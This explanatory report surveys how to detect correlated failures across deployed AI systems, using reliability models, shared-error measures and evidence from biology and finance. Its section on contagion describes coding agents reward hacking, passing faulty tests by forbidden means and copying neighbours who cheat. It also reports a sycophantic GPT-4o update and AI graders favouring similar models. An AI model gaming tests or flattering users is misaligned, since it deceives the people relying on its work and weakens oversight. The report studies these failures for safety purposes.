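# Early-warning signals of correlated failure across deployed AI systems

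## What are correlated AI failures, and what counts as a warning of them?

Correlated AI failures are failures of two or more AI systems that occur together more often than they would if the systems failed independently. The systems can belong to different companies and do unrelated work. For example, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking software may both stop working, or start making the same mistake, because they send their requests to the same language model. A correlated failure is systemic if it is wide enough to disrupt a service or sector that depends on many AI systems.

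An early-warning signal is a measurement that changes long enough before a failure begins for someone to act. Economists have looked for such signals before banking crises, ecologists before lakes and fisheries collapse, and engineers before machines break down. AI researchers started looking much more recently and have borrowed most of their ideas from those fields.

### Many products, few models

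Most companies that sell AI products rent access to a model instead of training their own, in good part because training is so expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a state-of-the-art general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Market leaders also gain from their own success because they can train new models on data from the users of old ones, as the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said of the market as a whole. According to Bengio and colleagues, the result is a set of single points of failure, where one fault can reach healthcare, finance and education at the same time.

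Insurers have a direct interest in how many AI deployments share the same providers, because one fault could bring them thousands of claims in a week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions with little supervision. The 80% figure is less certain than it looks, because the paper also lists the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers among the quantities that nobody systematically tracks.

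A provider's failure need not take down every product that depends on it. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues say that most developers keep a backup with a rival provider, ready to take over. Backups work best against outages, which are easy to notice. They help less when a model keeps answering but its answers get worse, because nothing prompts the switch. A backup may also have the same weakness as the model it replaces. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, which is consistent with the correlated errors that researchers have measured between models.

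### Common cause, contagion and coincidence

A common cause is one fault or condition that makes several systems fail. For example, Trout and colleagues describe how researchers found a security flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that affected every agent on it and could have leaked customers' data. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) that worked on every major model would also be a common cause, even though the models are separate products.

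In contagion, a failure in one system raises the chance of failure in another. Vaid (2026) built networks of 256 coding agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* and found that 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on their task, compared with 2% of the rest.

Unconnected AI systems can fail at the same time by coincidence. The outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026 may have been coincidental. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* gives different explanations for two of them, a routing error for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, and trouble at a Memphis computing centre for Grok. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open the possibility of an unseen shared dependency. Some overlap is expected even between independent systems. If two such systems are each down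 for 1% of all hours, they will both be down for a little under one hour a year on average. This expected overlap is the baseline, and only joint failure beyond it calls for an explanation.

From outside, a common cause and contagion can look the same. In Vaid's experiments, cheating meant writing code that passed a faulty test by means the instructions forbade. All the agents in the networks ran on the same model and met the same kind of faulty test, but these common causes were not enough to explain the cheating. In teams of 7 and of 256 where the agents had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 314 cheated. In another experiment, a common cause did produce cheating. When Vaid added a sentence to the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents with nothing to copy cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Counting cheats alone would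 not have distinguished the two processes. Vaid could distinguish them because he controlled what each agent saw, and outside observers of commercial systems rarely have that control.

Contagion takes time, so early failures can warn of later ones. On the first problem in Vaid's networks, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, so someone watching the first round would have had some warning of the fourth. A common cause can make every system fail in the same minute, and then any advance warning has to come from the shared part itself.

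Contagion can also die out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve economists, models a fleet of agents as a network with a threshold. Below the threshold, a failure reaches a few neighbours and stops, while above it the failure can spread through much of the fleet. Whether real fleets are above or below such a threshold is unknown.

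### What a little dependence costs

Reliability engineers have a simple way to show why common causes deserve so much attention. The beta-factor model dates from 1974 and the nuclear industry, and Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, call it the de facto standard, since the international safety standard IEC 61508 adopted it. It splits the failure rate λ of a component into two parts:

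- independent failures, at a rate of (1 − β)λ
- shared failures, which hit every component of the group together, at a rate of βλ

The same split works for the chance of missing a fault. If a company runs AI-written code past three AI checkers that each miss 5% of faults, and the checkers err independently, the chance that all three miss the same fault is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If β is instead 10%, a tenth of each checker's misses are shared. Shared misses then occur with a chance of 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, and independent misses add less than 1 in 10,000 (0.045 cubed). A company that assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 40, and it couldn't detect the mistake from any single checker's error rate.

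| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, β = 1% | All miss, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | about 1 in 340 | about 1 in 140 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 200 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 200 |

When β is 10%, adding a fourth checker barely improves safety, but cutting β to 1% makes three checkers about eight times safer. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that when agents share a model, their shared exposure sets a minimum level of losses in the worst cases, and adding more agents doesn't lower it.

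The model is crude and tends to overstate the risk. It assumes that a shared failure disables the whole group, when a shared weakness may affect only two of three checkers. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that its predictions are about right for pairs of components but too pessimistic for larger groups, and engineers have since devised variants with separate parameters for failures that hit two, three or more components. So 1 in 200 is better read as a bad case than as a forecast. Estimating β is a larger problem for AI. Engineers estimate it from years of operating records, or from checklists on which experts score factors such as how alike the components are and how far apart they are. AI models have no such records, and a provider may replace a model before they could build up.

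### Precursors, onset and lead time

The onset is the moment a failure begins. A precursor is a signal that appears before the onset, and a coincident signal appears during the failure. After-the-fact detection finds the failure after it ends. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the onset. To illustrate the order of these events, suppose several companies' assistants use the same search index, and the index breaks.

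| Time | What happens | What an alarm at this point would be |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The index falls behind on its updates, but answers are still correct | A precursor, with a lead time of two hours |
| 11:00 | Assistants at several companies start giving wrong answers | (the onset) |
| 11:20 | Error rates climb at all of those companies | A coincident signal |
| Next day | Engineers compare logs and trace the errors to the index | After-the-fact detection |

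An alarm at 11:20 may still be very useful, since it can shorten the damage, but it is not a forecast. Monitors that detect a failure are easy to confuse with monitors that forecast one. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* with a small, well-defined failure, in which a language model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They tested monitors on three open models, marked the word fragment (token) at which each loop began, and fixed each monitor's alarm threshold in advance. A rule based only on the length of the response scored almost perfectly on the usual measure of how well a monitor separates failed responses from healthy ones, but it could never have given early warning because it fired only when the response hit the limit.

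Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better. On two of the three models, they raised their first alarm before most loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead, but on the third they mostly fired after the loop had begun. These results don't cover failures across many systems at once, but the same method applies. It defines the onset of failure separately from the alarm, sets the alarm threshold beforehand, and counts an alarm as a warning only if it comes before the onset. De Negri and colleagues also compared each monitor with random alarms, because an alarm that sounds often enough will precede every failure. How rare the failures are and how often the alarm is false therefore matter as much as the lead time.

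An evaluator has to decide when a systemic failure starts, a problem that doesn't arise with a looping response. If it starts with the first failure anywhere, a burst of early incidents comes too late to count as a warning. If it starts when, say, a tenth of the systems in a sector have failed, the same burst is a precursor. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to make it before looking at the alarms.

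A failure can leave little room for early warning. Trout and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in 2025 to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many people found it sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing users' delusions. If the failure began at release, even the earliest complaints were coincident signals, and a precursor would have had to appear in testing.

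### Vulnerability is not warning

Two systems that always fail in the same way are a standing vulnerability. An operator who knows this can tell that the next failure will be widespread, but not whether it will come tomorrow or in three years. A signal therefore counts as a warning only if it reflects a change.

The β in the engineers' model measures vulnerability. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2010), a set of lecture slides on predicting computer failures, makes the same distinction. It describes classical reliability theory as useful for long-term averages but not very good for short-term prediction, which relies on symptoms, the side effects of a fault that show up in measurements before anything breaks. Salfner's example is a memory leak, a bug that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs. A server with little memory is always vulnerable, but when free memory shrinks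 hour by hour, the server is heading for a crash and an engineer can estimate when it will happen.

The distinction is less clear when the dependence itself changes. If half the banks in a country moved to one model within a month, their errors would probably become more alike, and a monitor would correctly detect the increase. That increase would be more useful for estimating the size of the next failure than for predicting when it will happen.

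The remedy for a vulnerability is to reduce shared dependence, whereas the response to a warning is to pause or switch to a backup. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk at all and that only limits on dependence, set in advance, can. Their proof covers irreversible harm and assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action in time. A warning is still useful when an operator can halt or undo the agents' actions.

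### Five candidate signals

Five kinds of change are candidates for such a warning:

- Excess correlation is joint failure beyond the baseline, and a correlation spike, a rapid rise in measured correlation over a short period, might mean that a shared weakness has started to matter.
- Failure clustering, in which failures bunch in time or by type more tightly than chance would produce, might be the first small effect of a common cause.
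- Synchronized degradation, a loss of quality in several deployed systems over the same period without an outright outage, might come before one.
- A change in hostile inputs, which are inputs that people write to make an AI system misbehave, might mean that attackers have found something that works on many models.
- Slower recovery from small disturbances, known as critical slowing down in systems that approach a tipping point, might mean that the next disturbance will be one too many.

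No public record yet shows that any of these signals has repeatedly forecast a systemic AI failure. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found little research on predicting single points of failure in AI and no reliable method for predicting how failures spread. Eighteen months later Trout and colleagues reviewed the safety work of AI companies, universities and government institutes and found none that focused on modelling or tracking correlated failures across populations of agents. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers throughout and say the central open problem is calibration to real deployment data.

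Existing prediction work has a smaller scope. De Negri and colleagues predict trouble within a single response. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a model that monitors a single team of agents and decides after each step whether to raise an alarm. The model is meant to stop the run when a decisive error first becomes visible, which is an early warning for the task but too late to prevent the error.

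There is little public evidence on how well these signals predict failures, but this does not show that they are useless. Systemic AI failures have been rare, so there has been little to forecast. Public reports of failures in agent systems are also scarce, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes to companies protecting their reputations. Providers may hold unpublished data that would settle some of these questions.

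## When do AI systems fail together more often than expected?

Analysts can't observe how often AI systems would fail together if their failures were independent, so they have to calculate this baseline from assumptions. Under different but reasonable assumptions, the same data can indicate strong correlation or none.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. Some advocated N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-version form to control its slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

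*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

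To get a baseline, Knight and Leveson took each program's measured failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and assumed independence. The chance that no program fails on a given input is then P₀, and the chance that exactly one fails is P₁:

- P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)
- P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. That is about 126 inputs in a million. The researchers counted 1,255, about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the baseline. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared faults. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two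 angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against a baseline of 115. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

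The excess in this experiment depends heavily on which programs are compared. Joint failures were 3.7 times the baseline for all 48 programs, but 17 times for the Python programs alone, 85 times for Rust and 155 times for Pascal. The observed count was nearly constant, at 419 within each language and 429 overall, because almost the same inputs caused failures in all three. The ratio for the whole group is much lower because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, raised the baseline. Its expected overlaps with the other programs make up roughly 85 of the 115 joint failures in the overall baseline.

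Extra programs still improved reliability despite correlated failures. When Ron and colleagues had every possible trio of programs vote, average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that the majority makes. In a broader test of AI-written code, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models, Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have given. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

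### Hard inputs make independent systems fail together

Knight and Leveson's baseline assumes that a program is as likely to fail on one input as on any other. If some inputs are harder than others for everyone, systems with no flaw in common will still exceed it. Suppose that two models each answer the same questions, half of them easy and half hard:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
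| Each model's error rate | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both models err, with no shared flaw | 0.25% | 12.25% | 6.25% |
| Baseline from average error rates | | | 4% |

Within each group of items, the models err independently, so the chance that both err is the square of the group's error rate. That chance averages 6.25% over all items. An analyst who knows only that each model errs 20% of the time will expect 4% (0.20 × 0.20) and will report joint failures at 1.56 times the expected rate, even though the models have no common fault.

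The theorists Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it:

chance that both fail = (A's average failure rate × B's average failure rate) + covariance of the two failure rates across items

In the example, each model's error rate is 15 points above its average on hard items and 15 points below on easy ones, so the covariance is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, which is the gap between 4% and 6.25%. The covariance is positive when both systems tend to fail on the same items. It can be negative if each system is strong where the other is weak, and then the two fail together less often than independent systems would. Ghanem proposes testing a coding model and its checker directly by measuring whether the checker misses the coding model's flaws more often than it misses flaws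 from other sources.

A company that relies on the two models in the example should plan for both to fail on 6.25% of items, whatever causes the overlap. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing one model with another for which the same items are hard would not help, but sending those items to a person would.

Busy hours can make services go down together, much as hard items can make models err together. The earlier estimate of a little under one hour of overlap a year, for two services that are each down 1% of the time, assumes that outages are equally likely at all hours. If all their downtime falls in the busiest third of hours, each is down for 3% of those hours, and the expected overlap triples to about 2.6 hours a year, even without any shared dependency.

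### Measuring shared errors in language models

Researchers have measured shared errors between language models mostly with multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the simplest measure:

agreement when both err = (questions on which both models pick the same wrong option) / (questions on which both models are wrong)

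Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Pairs there agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Almost every pair agreed more often than random picks would. One pair on HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. The measure could therefore help outsiders find dependencies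 that companies don't disclose.

Tempting wrong answers inflate this measure, but hard questions alone don't, because it ignores how often both models are wrong. If the three wrong options of a question attract 75%, 15% and 10% of all errors, two models that err independently will pick the same one about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which is the HELM average. That average might therefore reflect only well-designed trick options, or it might also reflect misconceptions that the models learned from the same web pages. The figure can't distinguish these explanations, which may not always be distinct.

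Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that allows for accuracy. They began with an existing one, error consistency, in which two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

- expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)
- error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

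Two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which means that they show half of the excess agreement that is possible. The drawback is that two different wrong answers count as agreement, and that a model's confidence plays no role. Goel and colleagues fixed both problems in a measure they named chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It keeps the second formula but changes what goes into it:

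- observed agreement = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer option o, and the sum runs over all the options
- expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less. An independent model here is one that gives the right answer the same probability on every question and splits the rest evenly among the wrong options, so the baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder than others or some wrong answers being more tempting.

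When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of other models, the graders gave higher marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA. The average correlation was 0.84, and for each grader a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after adjusting for the graded models' actual accuracy. An AI checker is therefore likely to be lenient towards mistakes it would have made itself.

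Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, concentrated on the failures that a backup or a second opinion should prevent, and left out the questions that both models get right. They put the questions of ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. For any two models this gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question, from which they calculated the rate of correlated wrong answers (CWA):

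- CWA = (pairs of answers that are wrong and identical) / (pairs in which at least one answer is wrong)
- expected CWA = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)
- κ = (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and the fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The factor h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimated h from the other 36 models, so their baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, because p₁ and p₂ are averages over a whole benchmark.

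The two models from the worked example show what this omission does. Suppose that every question has just two options, so that two wrong answers are always identical, and that the models commit fully to one answer:

| Measure | If errors were independent at the average rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both models get wrong | 4% | 6.25% |
| Agreement when both err | 100% | 100% |
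| Error consistency and CAPA | 0 | 0.14 |
| Tieman and Markou's κ | 0 | 0.08 |

Positive values of CAPA and κ can therefore arise without any shared flaw. When Tieman and Markou grouped their 703 pairs of models by how differently the models write, the average κ of the groups ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17. These values may be positive partly because some questions are hard for most models.

Their main result is less exposed to this problem because it concerns which pairs share more errors than others. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two responses compress together than apart, a rough test of shared patterns. After removing the effect of how often each character occurs, they found that pairs with more distinct writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even when they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.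 The association is modest (average rank correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), but an operator could calculate the compression measure without an answer key and before anything has failed. The measure would reveal a vulnerability to shared failure but would not show whether one was approaching.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

When models give probabilities instead of answers, researchers can correlate the size of their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The correlations were about as high after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had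 probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and both models share the same outcome, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. For example, two forecasters who know nothing about a set of questions, half of which turn out "yes", might independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any of the three correlations between the models.

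The right baseline for the real models would be different, since their forecasts contained information, but Spiro doesn't calculate one. He compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters. That comparison is fair only if the humans answered similar questions and the researchers defined errors the same way. The three models may well share biases, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, by 7 to 14 points. But a correlation of 0.8 on this measure is weak evidence of how much bias they share.

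### More accurate models share more errors

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kim's statistical model of the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. A shared developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared architecture (8).

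If the models are converging, then as companies upgrade to better models, failures will become rarer but a larger share of them will be joint. A second provider would offer less protection each year. But the pattern could also come from the questions. A strong model's few remaining errors are concentrated on the hardest questions and those with the most plausible wrong answers, where other strong models also fail.

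Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 1% of questions and two good models both know the correct answers to them. The models will appear to make the same mistake on that 1%. If each scores 95%, independence predicts joint errors on only 0.25% of questions, so the faulty key alone produces four times as many as expected. If each scores 60%, independence predicts 16%, and an extra percentage point would barely show. Apparent correlation would therefore increase with accuracy even if the models' real errors were independent.

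### Putting difficulty into the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the reported correlation survives when the baseline includes difficulty. They took the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and borrowed a tool from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its basic form:

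probability that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, and aᵢ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Given these quantities, the formula treats the models' results as independent. The researchers then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated these residuals between models. Any correlation that remains is in excess of what the formula predicts.

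Jo and colleagues first fitted the formula with the same difficulty for every item and found strong positive correlations, as the earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially and some became slightly negative. They had treated each answer option as a separate item, so "difficulty" also included how tempting a particular wrong option was. The baseline therefore covered both of the innocent explanations above, hard questions and tempting answers, which together accounted for most of the apparent correlation.

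This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own errors. If nearly all the models in a dataset share a weakness, nearly all of them will fail the same questions, and the fitting procedure will classify those questions as hard. A second experiment showed this effect with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees and have a lot in common with one another. When Jo and colleagues analysed the forests alone, they found hardly any excess correlation. The correlation among the forests became visible as they added models of other types, and finally 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random. The added models succeeded on some of the questions that the forests failed, which showed that those questions were not hard in general.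 Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked uncorrelated until the analysis included other companies' models.

A theorem in the paper gives a mathematical basis for the reasoning behind this difficulty estimate. The deeper problem has no technical fix, because for any pattern of joint failures there is a baseline under which the systems count as independent. To prove this, let the hidden property of each question be the complete list of which models will get it right. Once the list is known, every model's result is certain, and certain results can't be correlated. With m models there are at most 2^m such lists, so the baseline is enormous but finite. Nobody would use it in practice, but less extreme baselines remove some of the correlation. When Jo and colleagues gave the models more and more separate dimensions of ability, the leftover correlation moved steadily towards zero.

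A flexible baseline can hide the fault a monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a fault in one widely used model makes 50 medical products give the wrong dose for a particular drug. A baseline fitted to those products would treat questions about this drug as hard, so the shared errors would look expected.

Another theorem shows that diversity among models and questions limits the error in the fitted abilities and difficulties. Jo and colleagues measure this diversity with an index, h, of how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least (it is unrelated to the h in Tieman and Markou's formula). The upper bound on the error is proportional to 1/√h, so with a quarter of the diversity, the bound doubles. Estimates of difficulty that imply different correlations then fit the data almost equally well.

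On the HELM leaderboard, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or too alike for the test to work. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that roughly matched developer and model family, but not subjects such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real excess correlation exists in the Hugging Face data. This conclusion assumes that a common origin is part of what an analyst wants to detect, and that the baseline should not explain it away.

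A baseline can also be defined by removing one cause of correlated failure, such as shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, compares models that learn from the same data with models that each learn from their own. If training on a fresh dataset produces a model that fails on a given input with probability q, then k models trained on separate datasets all fail on it with probability qᵏ. Hard inputs have a high q, so the baseline already accounts for difficulty, and any joint failure above it is due to the shared data. This definition of independence is unusually clear, but it can't be applied in practice to large language models, because nobody can collect a separate internet-sized dataset for each one.

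### Choices to make before measuring

Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the baseline on theoretical grounds before looking at the results, to justify their selection of models and questions, and to repeat the analysis with every baseline they consider reasonable. If the conclusion changes, they should investigate why, as the researchers did when they examined the clusters. For someone who watches deployed systems and wants to report that joint failures are above the baseline, this means settling several things in advance:

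- The event. Both systems being wrong, both giving the same wrong answer, and both being offline are different events with different baselines.
- The systems and the inputs. The comparison should include some systems unlike the ones under suspicion, and one very unreliable system can distort the result, as it did in the replication by Ron and colleagues.
- What the baseline may explain away. Accuracy, difficulty and busy hours are reasonable candidates. A common provider or model family is not, if the purpose is to detect shared dependence.
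- The data behind the baseline. Difficulty estimates should come from an earlier period and then stay fixed, because estimates that include the current failures can absorb a new common fault.
- The size of excess that counts, and its margin of error. Tieman and Markou's 703 pairs come from only 38 models, and each model appears in 37 pairs. They therefore calculated their intervals by resampling models, since treating the pairs as separate pieces of evidence would have made the results look too certain.

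Accounting for the mix of inputs is especially important in live services, where it changes all the time. Suppose that in the worked example the share of hard items falls from a half to a fifth. Each model's error rate drops from 20% to 11%, and the share of items that both get wrong drops from 6.25% to 2.65%. The baseline calculated from average error rates drops faster, from 4% to 1.21%, so the ratio of joint failures to the baseline rises from about 1.6 to 2.2. An observer tracking that ratio would report that the models were becoming more correlated, even though the only change was that users were asking easier questions. With separate baselines for easy and hard items, the ratio would have been 1 throughout.

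## Does correlation rise before a systemic failure?

Systems that usually fail for separate reasons may fail for the same reason under the same strain. If the strain builds gradually, their behaviour might become more alike before any of them breaks down, and a monitor could detect this and sound an alarm. Biologists and economists have tested versions of this idea for decades and found that correlation often rises during a crisis, but there is much less evidence that it rises beforehand.

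### How a shared load could produce a spike

Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009), in *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, explain the idea with a simple model. Many similar systems face one harmful factor, such as cold or pollution, and each has a limited resource for coping with it. The pressure that remains after a system has used its resource is ψ, and it affects whatever an observer measures about the system, x:

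- ψ = f − aR if f is greater than aR, and 0 otherwise
- x = μ + lψ + ε

Here f is the intensity of the harmful factor, R is the system's resource, and a is how well the resource works. μ is the normal value of x, l is the sensitivity of x to pressure, and ε is random variation specific to that system.

While every system has enough resources to handle f, ψ is zero and the measurements vary only because of ε, so they are only weakly correlated. As f grows, the systems with the smallest resources run out first, and their measurements start to follow f. More systems then run out, until f drives the measurements of the whole group.

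The size of the effect depends on how much the shared pressure varies compared with each system's own noise. For two equally sensitive systems under the same pressure:

correlation = S / (S + V)

S is the variance from the shared pressure, and V is the variance of each system's own noise. The correlation is 0 without pressure, 0.5 when S equals V, and 0.8 when S is four times V. Each system's total variance, S + V, also grows as S grows. Gorban and colleagues therefore expect correlation and variance to rise together as a crisis approaches.

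The response times of AI services that run in the same computing centre might become correlated before any request fails. They vary for separate reasons while the centre has spare capacity, but when it is nearly full, every surge in demand slows all the services at once. This warning sign would not appear before a failure caused by a faulty update, because no strain builds up first.

### Evidence from organisms and share prices

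Much of the biological evidence compares a group under stress with a similar unstressed group. In one study that Gorban and colleagues review, researchers took needles from ten Scots pines near a coal-fired power station and from ten pines in cleaner forest. The average chemical composition of the needles did not differ reliably between the two groups, but the correlations between the chemicals did. The sum of all correlations stronger than 0.5, called G, was 17.3 near the power station and 3.8 in the cleaner forest, and the variance was about 2.6 times as high near the station. The researchers could therefore detect strain from the correlations that they could not detect from the averages, but the station had been running for 45 years by then, so the strain had begun long before.

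A study of people who moved to the Russian Far North also took measurements too late to show whether correlation rose before illness. Six months after the move, G for six enzymes in white blood cells was 5.8 among the 54 people who had already fallen ill while adapting, compared with 1.4 among the 98 who had stayed well.

High correlation does not always mean greater danger. Doctors followed more than 100 patients for ten days after a heart attack and found that correlations between their physiological measurements were higher, and rising, among those who survived. Among those who died, correlations stayed low apart from a brief jump on the seventh day. An alarm triggered by high correlation would mostly have flagged the survivors. Gorban and colleagues suggest that correlation rises under stress and falls once the body can no longer cope. Twelve years later, in *Dynamic and Thermodynamic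 Models of Adaptation*, Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2021) still described the evidence on correlations near death as ambiguous and found none of the theories they reviewed completely satisfactory.

Their review does include a case in which correlation rose before a crisis. In the years before Ukraine's 2014 crisis, the total correlation between 19 common public fears rose by about 64% and their variance by 29%. However, we can't tell from a single crisis how often fears become more correlated without a crisis following.

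Gorban and colleagues examined the share prices of 30 of the largest companies on the London stock market from January 2006 to November 2008. For each day, they calculated the correlations between the companies' returns over the previous 20 trading days and added up those above 0.5. The total rose when the market fell and dropped when the market recovered, but it gave no advance warning.

Gorban and colleagues had more success when they compared days instead of companies. Two days are strongly correlated if the shares that did better than average on one day also did better than average on the other, or consistently did worse. Increases in this measure typically came about two working weeks before a fall in the market. The increases were small, though, and some falls happened without one. Gorban and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and it still needs a test on other markets and years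 because they noticed the pattern in the same data they used to illustrate it.

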